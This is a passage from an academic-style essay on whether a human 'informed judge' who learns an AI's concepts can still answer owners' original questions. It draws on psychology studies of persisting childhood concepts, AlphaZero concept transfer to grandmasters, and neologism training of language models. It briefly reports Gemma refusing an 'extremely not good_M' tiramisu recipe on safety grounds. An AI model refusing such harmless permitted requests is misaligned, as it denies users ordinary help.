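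An informed judge has an advantage here because she has values and doesn't have to infer them from labels. The essay suggests that a copy of a human mind running on a computer could study an AI's model and extend the concept of a diamond for the rest of us. We would trust the copy because it shares our values. So the argument that extending concepts requires values is a reason to want a judge, provided her training doesn't change her values. Even if her values stayed the same, her standard could shift, as the experiments with dots and proposals suggest.

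### Disagreement on Moral Twin Earth

One reply to the objection is that the judge and the parents can have different standards for harm and still talk about the same thing. "New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth" (1991), by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, supports this. They were arguing against Richard Boyd, who had extended semantic externalism to moral words. On his view, "wrong" refers to whatever property in the world regulates people's use of the word.

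Horgan and Timmons imagine a planet like ours except that its people are more prone to guilt and less to sympathy. Consequences for people's well-being regulate the use of "wrong" on Earth, while certain duties regulate it on Moral Twin Earth. If someone breaks a promise and everyone is better off, a visitor from Earth will say that this wasn't wrong, and her host will say that it was. If Boyd is right, they mean different things by "wrong" and don't disagree, like two people who use "water" for H₂O and XYZ. But most readers feel that they do disagree. Both use "wrong" to decide what to do and whom to blame, and they can't both get their way. Horgan and Timmons conclude that this practical role, and not the property that regulates the word's use, makes it natural to translate one "wrong" as the other.

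By the same reasoning, if the judge says that D harms children and the parents say that it doesn't, they disagree about what the nursery should prevent, so the parents can't dismiss her answer as about something else. They can ask for her reasons, and she might persuade them. This is an improvement over the cases of miasma and the oil inspector's fish, where an expert could be right by her own standard without addressing the other person's.

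However, the parents lose any assurance that her answer follows their standard. If only practical role matters, a question about harm counts as the same question after almost any change in what people consider harm, so the parents learn very little from knowing that it is the same. They may have wanted to know whether their child was hurt, and instead learn what the judge thinks they should mind.

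The reply also suits "wrong" better than "harm". Someone could think almost any action wrong, but a person who said that a burned flag was harmed in the way a burned child was would seem to misunderstand the word "harm". Harm has to make somebody's life go worse, so its practical role alone can't determine its meaning.

Philosophers dispute the thought experiment too. Janice Dowell argues in "The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth" (2016) that our reactions are poor evidence about the meaning of words in a language nobody speaks. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that people can disagree while meaning different things by a word, because they may be disputing how to use it. Two parents who argue over whether losing a game is "harm" may agree on every fact and be arguing over which standard to adopt. If Plunkett and Sundell are right, the sense of disagreement on Moral Twin Earth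 is real but doesn't show that the two sides share a question.

### A change the asker would endorse

Another reply is to use the asker's own approval as the test. In a forum debate about how an AI should pursue human values, one participant proposed that the AI should work out what concepts people have, adjust them in ways people would endorse on reflection, and then use the adjusted concepts. On this view, the parents are still asking the same question after the meaning of "harm" changes if they would accept the change after careful thought. They would probably accept counting a painless brain injury as harm, but not every lost game.

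The proposal lets the right person decide, but it may allow more than one answer. Someone else in the debate imagined a person who justifies nearly everything she values by saying that it makes her ancestors happy, and who then learns that her ancestors no longer exist in any form. She could give up those values, keep them all without the justification, reinterpret "making ancestors happy" as a figure of speech, or keep most of the values and drop the ones that only made sense as ancestor worship. She might endorse any of these, depending on whom she talked to first.

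It also matters when she endorses the change. If we ask the judge after her training, she will assess her new standard for harm by values that the training may have altered, and almost any stable change will pass. If we ask the parents beforehand, their approval means more, but someone has to describe the change to them in words they understand. An imaginary parent who knows everything and keeps her old values would avoid both problems, but we would need to know how she could learn everything and keep her values, which is what we wanted to learn from the test.

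Even a change that the parents fully approve of can leave them asking a new question. People who had believed in miasma were right to welcome questions about germs, but they knew they had stopped asking about bad air. The parents' approval shows that the new question is worth answering, but not that it is the same as the original. Parents who asked about yesterday's injury for a lawsuit would need the original question answered.

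Endorsing a change is also different from endorsing the answers it produces. A student in Levari's experiment could have stood by every answer as she gave it. But she had agreed to judge the same dot the same way, so she would presumably have rejected the shift if someone had shown it to her. Parents who approve the judge's verdicts one at a time could likewise let her standard drift a long way without endorsing that change.

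The parents would have to see the drift to approve or reject it. Levari and colleagues detected drift by comparing people's answers to the same shades early and late, so the participants didn't have to notice it themselves. Developers could record how the judge answers a set of ordinary cases before her training, mix the same cases in with others at intervals, and show the parents any answer that changes. If her answer about a lost game changed, that would show her standard had moved, since she has known all along what losing a game involves. A new answer about the contented, less curious children would be harder to interpret, because she may have learned something about them that the parents don't know.

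## Trained scientists who keep their childhood concepts

The case against the informed judge is strongest if learning a new concept removes the old one. If she still had both, she could keep the owner's model, apply *c*, and answer the original question when asked. Schooling is a rough test of whether people keep both, and almost everyone has been through it. Children have their own ideas about weight, heat and life, teachers try to replace many of these ideas, and a few of the children become scientists.

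### One concept that becomes two

The psychologist Susan Carey argues that children do more than add facts to the concepts they start with. "On Differentiation" (1985), which she wrote with Carol Smith and Marianne Wiser, examines children's concepts of weight and density. Adults distinguish an object's weight from its density, which is how heavy it is for its size. Young children seem to use a single concept, something like heaviness, for both. When asked which of two objects was made of the heavier kind of stuff, many young children chose the heavier object, even if it was heavier only because it was bigger.

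Suppose a 10-cubic-centimeter steel block weighs about 79 grams and a 40-cubic-centimeter aluminum block weighs about 108. An adult asked which is heavier can say that the aluminum block weighs more but steel is the denser metal. A child with a single concept for weight and density can't see that there are two questions. If the blocks were the same size, the answer to both would be steel, and the child's question would survive by the rule for refinements.

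Carey thinks children do more than refine their concept of heaviness as they grow up, because they start with a different standard for it. Young children judge heaviness by how a thing feels in the hand, so many of them say that a grain of rice weighs nothing. An adult can't accept this, because a sack of rice would then weigh nothing too. Carey concluded that some of children's beliefs about heaviness can't be translated exactly into adult terms, which is a small-scale case of what Kuhn called incommensurability. Concepts can also merge, as when children who had thought of animals and plants as quite different begin to group them as living things.

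The psychologist Andrew Shtulman has done much of the later work on such changes. Shtulman (2014) contrasts the discovery of Neptune, which astronomers could understand with their existing theory, with the discovery that the Earth goes around the Sun, which required a new one. If learning a new theory takes old concepts apart to build new ones, people should no longer be able to think with the old concepts. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) tested this prediction in *Ghosts of Theories Past*.

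### Two hundred statements

They gave 65 undergraduates 200 statements from ten subjects, including fractions, germs, evolution and heat. The students judged each statement true or false as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Children's theories and science agree on half of the statements and conflict on the other half, as these examples about matter show.

| Statement | Childhood theory | Science |
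|---|---|---|
| Rocks are composed of matter | true | true |
| Numbers are composed of matter | false | false |
| Fire is composed of matter | true | false |
| Air is composed of matter | false | true |

In all ten subjects, the students were less accurate on the conflicting statements than on the agreeing ones. For matter, they got 61% of the conflicting statements right and 90% of the agreeing ones. They were also slower on the conflicting statements, by 0.1 to 0.6 seconds depending on the subject, and they remained slower when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers. If the childhood theory had disappeared, the conflicting statements should have been no harder than the agreeing ones.

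In 2012 Shtulman and Valcarcel published a larger version with 150 students. They found the conflict between scientific knowledge and first intuitions in 86% of the 50 concepts they tested, and nearly every student showed it. Occidental College's *science fact or fiction* summarizes the study with a line from the paper, that scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace" people's first intuitions.

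Many of these students had never fully learned the new theory, so they are poor substitutes for an informed judge. In the 2011 study, they got 47% of the conflicting statements about evolution right and 50% of those about mechanics, no better than guessing. Some statements may also be hard for reasons unrelated to childhood concepts. A flame consists largely of hot gas and soot, so a chemist might hesitate to deny that fire is made of matter.

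Shtulman and Valcarcel also expected theories that people give up late, such as those about evolution and waves, to interfere more than theories they give up early. The text of the 2011 paper reports an average delay of 0.51 seconds for the late topics and 0.38 for the early ones. But the paper's figures for each topic average 0.30 seconds for the late topics and 0.38 for the early ones, which is the opposite pattern. Both sets of figures show the basic delay, but it is uncertain whether theories given up late interfere more.

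### Biologists who hesitate over plants

Professional scientists are a better test. *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge* (Goldberg and Thompson-Schill, 2009) asked people to decide quickly whether words named living things. Young children tend to treat whatever moves by itself as alive, so they often include the sun and leave out trees. An earlier study of about 30 undergraduates, *Does Adult Category Verification Reflect Child-like Concepts?* (Goldberg, 2001), found that adults were over 50 milliseconds slower and almost 10% less accurate when confirming that plants such as tulips are alive than when confirming that animals such as tigers are.

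In the 2009 study, Goldberg and Thompson-Schill repeated the task with university biology professors. The professors taught at Yale and Johns Hopkins and had an average of 25 years of teaching experience, according to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*. They had less trouble with plants than students did, but still found plants harder than animals. They did no better than the students with nonliving things such as rivers and clouds.

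No biology professor doubts that a tulip is alive, so this is good evidence that part of a childhood concept can remain after someone masters its replacement. But the part that remains could be very small, perhaps just a stronger association of "alive" with animals than with plants.

Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, gave the 200 statements to 104 students and 48 older adults, who averaged 65 years old and included 21 professors. The delay on conflicting statements averaged 0.36 seconds for the students and 0.69 seconds for the older adults, who were slower on everything.

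| Older adults | Number | Accuracy gap | Delay on conflicting statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not professors | 27 | 20 points | 0.72 s |
| Humanities professors | 11 | 13 points | 0.82 s |
| Science professors | 10 | 9 points | 0.46 s |

Shtulman and Harrington found no significant difference between the three delays and concluded that scientists are no more immune to the conflict than other people. But the scientists had the shortest delay, and with only ten of them, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The scientists also came from six departments and answered questions on all ten subjects, a problem Shtulman and Young (2024) acknowledge in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*. They add that a biologist who studies reactions inside cells may not think about whether plants are alive any more often than anyone else does.

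A delay can also have causes other than a surviving concept. *More than true or false*, a study of claims about science and society, found that people were slower to accept true claims that conflicted with their prior beliefs than those that fitted them. Such a conflict need not involve two concepts, since someone can be slow to accept a surprising fact about vaccines while using "vaccine" just as everyone else does. Shtulman and Harrington reply that, in most subjects, the delay affected at least four of the five concepts they tested, which points more to a connected theory than to a few isolated beliefs.

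Studies of Alzheimer's disease suggest that childhood concepts can leave more than a delay in adults' answers. Shtulman and Harrington describe research in which patients under no time pressure judged the sun and wind to be alive, and flowers and trees not to be. Healthy people of the same age did not make these mistakes. The patients may have recovered a childhood standard for what is alive, which they had suppressed for 60 years or more. Or they may have lost their knowledge of biology and judged afresh by what moves, as a child does. In either case, they were not choosing to use an old concept while keeping the new one, as the judge would have to.

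Ordinary life may help keep old concepts available. Shtulman and Harrington note that we still talk about "sunrise" and "warm coats", and that a coat does feel as if it makes heat. A biologist goes home to people who talk this way. A judge who spent months thinking in an AI's ontology might hear the old concepts much less often, so she could retain them less well than scientists do.

### Better answers, same delay

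Shtulman and Young tried to reduce the conflict by teaching. They had 138 undergraduates judge statements about life and matter, then study one of the two topics for about seven minutes and judge new statements. On the studied topic, accuracy on conflicting statements rose from 81% to 92%, and the gap between conflicting and agreeing statements fell from 10 points to 4. The students also became faster, but they gained no more speed on the studied topic than on the other, so practice probably explains the gain. In *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, Young and Shtulman (2020) gave a shorter version of the experiment to 142 children aged 5 to 12. The children also became more accurate, but the lesson did not make them any faster than practice did.

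In another experiment, Shtulman and Young showed 100 undergraduates pictures between the statements. Some saw diagrams of forces before judging whether clouds have weight, and others saw dumbbells and scales. The diagrams made people slightly more accurate but no faster. Shtulman and Young suggest that "Clouds have weight" brings to mind both a scientific sense of weight, which applies to all matter, and an everyday sense, which doesn't apply to clouds. They think the diagrams help people choose the scientific one.

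If that is right, a student who answers "no" may be correctly answering a question about everyday weight, though the experimenters count it as an error. It also suggests that a reminder can change which concept a person answers with. Developers might help a judge this way, for example by showing her ordinary scenes from the owner's life before asking about the diamond. But students were no more likely to use the everyday sense with pictures of dumbbells than with no pictures, and nobody asked them to use it on purpose.

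### Misremembering what one used to think

Other research suggests that learning something makes people worse at judging what they would have said without it. Baruch Fischhoff's "Hindsight ≠ Foresight" (1975) is the classic study of hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one would have expected it. He asked people to read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimate the chances of four outcomes. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57%.

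In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew an outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave it too high a probability. Fischhoff's instruction, which is close to one that developers might give the judge, failed much as the instruction to stay consistent failed with Levari's blue dots.

Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named a related problem "the curse of knowledge" in 1989. In their experiment, people who knew companies' actual earnings guessed what less informed people had forecast. Their guesses were biased toward the actual earnings, even though accurate guesses earned money. When people traded on their guesses in a market, the bias fell by about half. Pamela Hinds (1999) found that experts were worse than people with moderate experience at predicting how long beginners would take to learn a task.

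The curse of knowledge can also affect what people think words mean. Boaz Keysar and Bridget Bly (1995) taught people old idioms that few of them knew, such as "the goose hangs high". Some learned the original meaning, that things look good, and others learned the opposite. Each group came to see the meaning it had learned as the natural one and expected people who had never heard the idiom to understand it that way. Similarly, a judge who learned a new standard for "diamond" could believe that anyone would have meant this by the word.

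Later work suggests that some of these effects are smaller than the first studies implied. A 1991 review of 122 studies of hindsight bias by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham found an average correlation of only 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. A 2004 review of 95 studies by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues found that knowing the outcome raised estimates by an average of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

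Susan Birch and Paul Bloom reported in 2007 that adults who knew where someone had moved a girl's violin were more likely to expect her to look there, even though she had not seen the move. This happened only when the new location was a plausible place to look. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran seven larger experiments and found the effect again, but estimated it at less than half its original size.

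Even a small bias could matter if an AI's plan is borderline. But most of these experiments test something the judge doesn't need to do. Fischhoff's readers had to set aside a fact, whereas the judge should keep every fact she has learned, including that a thief took the stone, and set aside only her new standard for what counts as a diamond. Keysar and Bly's idiom experiments are closer to her task because people who had learned a new meaning had to judge how others would understand the same words.

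### Interference and deliberate use

A concept can influence a person who cannot use it. Someone who grew up with a French keyboard and switched to an English one may still hit Q when she wants A, but be unable to fill in a blank chart of the French layout. Her mistakes show that the old habit survives, but it doesn't help her answer questions about where the keys are.

Like the wrong keystrokes, the delays of Shtulman's professors show that a childhood concept, or some remnant of it, still competes with the new one on familiar examples. To answer the original question, a judge must be able to choose the old concept, apply it to an unfamiliar case, and keep her new concept from influencing the answer. A biologist's slight delay over "tulip" doesn't show that she can do any of this, and someone who shows no delay might still be able to say how she used to classify things.

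People can use some old theories deliberately. Navigators who steer by the stars treat them as fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth, and they find their position correctly in places they have never been. Shtulman and Young also applied childhood theories to new cases when they wrote their test, deciding, for example, that rainbows occupy space according to intuition but not according to science. But navigators have written rules and psychologists have decades of research on children, so they don't have to rely on remembering how things once seemed. This suggests that the diamond's owner should write down as much as she can about what she means before anyone trains the judge.

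Science teachers are a more ordinary example. Philip Sadler and colleagues (2013) asked 181 of them to answer 20 test questions and, for each, pick the wrong answer students would choose most often. Teachers who knew the right answer didn't always know the popular wrong one. When a question had a very popular wrong answer, students learned more if their teacher could identify it. So knowing the science and thinking like someone who doesn't know it seem to be partly separate abilities, and a good judge would need both.

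### An experiment on using an old concept

Researchers could test deliberate use by recruiting people who share a concept and recording how they apply it to a set of cases. They would then train a randomly chosen half in an ontology that gives the same word a different standard, until that half used the new standard fluently. The other half would learn something unrelated. Both groups would then judge new cases on which the two standards give different answers, with all relevant facts stated in words everyone understands.

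The trained people would answer once in their own way and once as they would have used the word before the training, with a reward for accuracy. Let *m* be how often untrained people agree with the most common answer in their own group. Let *b* be how often trained people give that answer when they respond in their own way, and *a* how often they give it when they try to use the old concept. As long as *m* is greater than *b*, a simple score for deliberate use is

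R = (*a* − *b*) / (*m* − *b*).

A score of 1 means trained people can use the old concept as well as those who never gave it up, and a score of 0 means the instruction makes no difference. If *m* is 90%, *b* is 20% and *a* is 70%, then R = (70 − 20)/(90 − 20) = 50/70, or about 0.71. Researchers should also ask people how confident they are in each answer, because a judge who knows when she has lost the old concept can warn the owner.

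A third group could start without the old concept, learn the new one, and then read a written description of the old one. If they scored as well as the people who once used it, memory of the old concept would add little beyond the description. Developers would then have more reason to worry about what the owner fails to write down than about what the judge forgets.

This experiment can use only cases that untrained people understand, since their answers are the standard. It can't test the judge on the cases she is needed for, because nobody can describe those in the old terms, so there are no untrained answers to compare hers with. A high score would be a reason to trust her on those cases too, but that reason weakens the further the AI's ontology is from anything the owner could have described.

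## Chess grandmasters taught AlphaZero's concepts

Unlike biologists, who learn their new concepts from other people, an informed judge would have to learn hers from a machine. Four chess grandmasters have done this on a small scale, with concepts researchers extracted from Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues described the study in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, and published the final version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

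AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible moves and replies. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers can accurately read many human chess concepts from the network, even though it never trained on human games. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

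### Extracting a concept

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can learn and use to solve a task. They assume that AlphaZero encodes a concept as a direction in its network's internal activity. For each chess position, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, *z*. A concept vector *v* is a list of the same length, and the dot product *v* · *z* measures how strongly the concept is present.

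They searched for concept vectors as follows.

1. They chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. These positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late in its training.
2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and some lines that it had considered and rated worse.
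3. They looked for a vector on which the preferred line scored at least as high as a worse line at every step. If *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the network's activity after *t* moves of the preferred line and the worse line, this means *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t* up to the end of the line.
4. They favored vectors with few non-zero entries, to leave out irrelevant information.

If a plan's purpose is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality in the third step is reversed.

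This method produces many vectors without describing what they mean, and some represent ideas that people already have or that apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore used two filters. The first tested whether another AI could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students learned more from positions that shared a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

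The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each vector separately from patterns of network activity in grandmasters' games and from those in AlphaZero's own games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter, leaving about 1.7% of the original candidates (0.024 × 0.729).

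The novelty filter compares games, so a concept that passed it might not be new to grandmasters. They might already know the idea but consider it too risky to play.

### Before and after AlphaZero's solutions

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. Schut and colleagues kept the individual scores anonymous. Each player studied three or four concepts, with no overlap between players, and worked through three phases.

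1. The player solved four puzzles for each concept by choosing a move and explaining it.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The players never saw a name or description for any concept. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
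| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the ten that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report stronger evidence, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so changes that fit these results should give at least 0.3.

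The researchers present the study only as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the later puzzles may have been easier or that the players may have started looking for stranger moves. They compared the AI student with one trained on random positions, but they made no similar comparison for the grandmasters. The grandmasters' improvement could therefore have come from seeing any dozen of AlphaZero's solutions. The scores may also understate what the players learned, since the preprint describes players who mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another.

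It is also unclear whether the players learned a concept in each case. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness lets White give up the queen, usually valued at nine points, for a bishop and a knight worth six together. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare for pushing a pawn away from its own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what these plans have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, but may have learned only that material and king safety matter less than people think. The player could hold that new belief about chess without learning a new concept.

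### Did the players' question change?

Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster presumably asked which move was most likely to win. Afterward, the grandmaster may have asked the same question with better ideas about how to answer it, which would be enrichment, or may have started asking which move AlphaZero would play. We can't tell which from the scores, because they measure only agreement with AlphaZero.

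Other researchers deliberately use agreement with a machine as a test. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes measuring how well a person understands a machine's concept by how accurately she predicts where the machine would apply it. Similarly, in a user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people studied five images that strongly activated part of a vision model, worked out what that part responded to, and marked where it would respond in ten images. Tests like these can show that a judge has mastered an AI's concept, but not that she can still use her own. A judge who had replaced her concept with the AI's might even get the highest score.

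One grandmaster said AlphaZero's quiet queen move was "useful" because it kept out an enemy knight and protected a pawn, but called the pawn push it prepared "not natural". This player could apparently see the merits of AlphaZero's plan and still recognize that it broke the usual principles. That is better evidence that a person has kept an old standard than a biologist's slight delay over plants, which shows only interference. But nobody asked the players to solve new puzzles as they would have before the lessons.

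Another, more general reason to think that the question survived is that the rules of chess determine whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play, regardless of what a player has learned. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson calculated the result of every position in which a king and two bishops face a king and a knight. For more than a century, players had believed that the side with the knight could hold a draw by reaching a certain arrangement. Thompson found that the bishops generally win, though it can take 66 moves. Players accepted that they had been wrong, and they did not need to suppose that Thompson meant something new by "win".

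In the same endings, even "win" can need a more precise definition. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so some of Thompson's wins are draws in a tournament. The international chess federation allowed more moves in such endings for a few years, then returned to fifty in 1992. "Does this win?" could therefore be asked with or without the limit, but players could state both versions exactly and knew which one applied to their game.

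If "Is this a sound position?" means only that the position isn't lost against perfect play, the rules of chess settle the answer. But a player may also mean that her pieces work well together and that she can play the position without constant danger. The result of a game can't refute this, because a blunder by either player can decide the game whatever the position.

Suppose a pupil asks her coach whether to sacrifice her queen. The sacrifice wins with perfect play, but she would find the right moves only 40% of the time and would otherwise lose. A quiet move would win 30% of her games and draw the rest. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, she would average 0.40 points with the sacrifice and 0.65 with the quiet move. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's style differs from people's partly because it learned to play optimally, while people exploit their opponents'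 limited strength, time and energy. A coach who had absorbed AlphaZero's standard might call the sacrifice sound, even though the pupil was asking whether she should play it given her own ability.

### Questions with an external check

A question has an external check if something other than the judge's opinion can show that an answer is wrong, by a standard the asker already accepts. Only some questions about diamonds and harm have one.

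| Question | What could show that an answer is wrong? |
|---|---|
| Does this move win? | Playing out every reply under the rules |
| Will this stone scratch sapphire? | Trying it |
| Has anyone taken the owner's stone from the vault? | A continuous record of where the stone has been |
| Can the child still see? | An eye test |
| Is this a sound position? | Nothing beyond players' judgment |
| Is a reassembled stone still the owner's diamond? | Nothing beyond her decision |
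| Did losing a game harm the child? | Nothing beyond a judgment about what counts as harm |

The question about the stolen stone is like "Does this move win?" because both have a correct answer, and a judge can sincerely believe a wrong one. This is true even though nobody may be able to check the answer about the stone, just as nobody can play out every reply in most chess positions. The question about the reassembled stone is different, because the owner could know all the facts and still have something to decide.

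An external standard doesn't guarantee that a judge will keep to it. Chess players keep a stable concept of winning partly because they finish so many games. If a player began to count stalemate as a win, an arbiter would correct them within weeks. Developers could give a judge similar practice by staging thefts and correcting her if she began to call a vault secure when it held a replacement stone. They couldn't stage a theft that leaves an atom-for-atom copy, so her answer in that case would depend on whether she had learned to follow the stone's history or its appearance.

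Some studies of people learning from machines already use an external check, such as a reward or a working solution, which can show that people learned something useful without assuming that the machine is right. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), people learned a task from machine demonstrators and passed on what they learned over several generations. Groups that had started with machines earned higher rewards than all-human groups in each of the next four generations. In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 118 people discussed with a language model how to solve a problem and then carried out a solution alone. Neither check shows whether people can use the concepts they started with.

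Developers may need much more of this research before they know what to expect from an informed judge. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) call human learning "understudied" in the title of *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles partly to avoid having to describe AlphaZero's concepts. They point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble ideas people already have, and that a new concept may need a new word. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose more generally that people should coin words for machine concepts and for human concepts they want to teach to machines.

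One of their examples is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers found in a language model, whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call what it tracks sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has discovered. Carnap's "piscis" worked similarly. If Mitchill had told the jury that a whale is not a piscis, he would have reported the zoology correctly without changing what "fish" meant.

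Hewitt and colleagues grant that people may already be able to describe any machine concept in a long enough string of ordinary words, but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, as we would find if we had to define "house" every time we mentioned one. This is a good reply if the aim is convenient communication. But a long description could be better than a new word for the diamond's owner, because she could apply her own concept to it without learning anybody else's.

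Hewitt and colleagues also tested a way to teach a language model a new word. They added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small Google model, and trained only that word's embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word or part of a word. The rest of the model stayed frozen, so Gemma behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

To create the word good_M, researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained the word's embedding on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring ones. When they asked for an "extremely good_M" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for an "extremely not good_M" recipe, it refused on safety grounds. Across 50 samples of each kind, Gemma scored the first 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second 3.2. The difference is modest, but it gives people some idea of what Gemma scores highly without suggesting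 that they share its standard.

### A word that only machines understand

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on seven kinds of answer, including short, flattering and deliberately wrong ones. For each kind, they trained a new word on 2,100 examples and tried it on 100 new questions. On average, the word closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behavior and the examples. The smallest share was 36%, for long answers.

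Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what the new words meant. The model had never seen definitions of them, but it often gave useful ones. For example, it described the word for wrong answers as a "lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check these descriptions, they put them into prompts in place of the new word, a test they call plug-in evaluation. Descriptions that another model compiled from a questionnaire closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonyms.

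After learning a word for single-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack" among the word's synonyms. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini, a different and larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it shortens both models' answers but wouldn't suggest a short answer to a person.

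An AI's explanation of its concepts can mislead people. "Lack" is an ordinary English word that passes the plug-in test, but the owner of a vault would misunderstand it. The test shows that a description has the right effect on a model, and a translation for people would need a separate test on people. These experiments trained and tested models, so they also don't show whether a person who learns a new word keeps her old concepts intact.

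People could use the method in the other direction, to give an AI a word for one of their own concepts. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes training a new word on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower, with the word replacing the tower's name throughout. The owner could write down everything she means by her diamond and have developers train a word, diamond_H, on that description. This might capture more than her past answers do, but it would still leave out any case she didn't think to mention.

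### What the new word leaves undone

If a judge calls the structure-only concept "diamond_M", she can use it without changing what "diamond" means. "Is there a diamond_M on the pedestal?" is then visibly a different question from "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", so nobody will mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other. This matters most for changes in meaning that she wouldn't notice, because giving every concept she takes from the AI a new name by default doesn't depend on noticing them.

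But the owner still needs an answer to her question. In the earlier example with four histories, the judge could truthfully report a 0.90 probability that a diamond_M is on the pedestal, but the owner couldn't decide from that whether to accept the plan. Someone would have to tell her that a diamond_M might be a copy or a reassembled stone, and how likely each is. Coining a word doesn't provide this information, which is part of the translation map *c*.

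Hewitt and colleagues froze Gemma's existing weights while it learned a new word, but the judge also can't keep her other concepts fixed while she learns one. Trained scientists' old and new concepts interfere with each other, and a judge who spent months thinking about diamonds_M might start using "diamond" to mean diamonds_M. Developers would still need to check how she uses "diamond" against answers she gave before her training.

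For harm, a description may not be enough to connect the new word to the old question. If the nursery's judge calls brain state D harm_M, the parents know she isn't claiming harm in their sense. But if D has no effect they recognize, they still have to decide for themselves whether it matters to them, even though the judge has mastered the AI's ontology and has a word for D.
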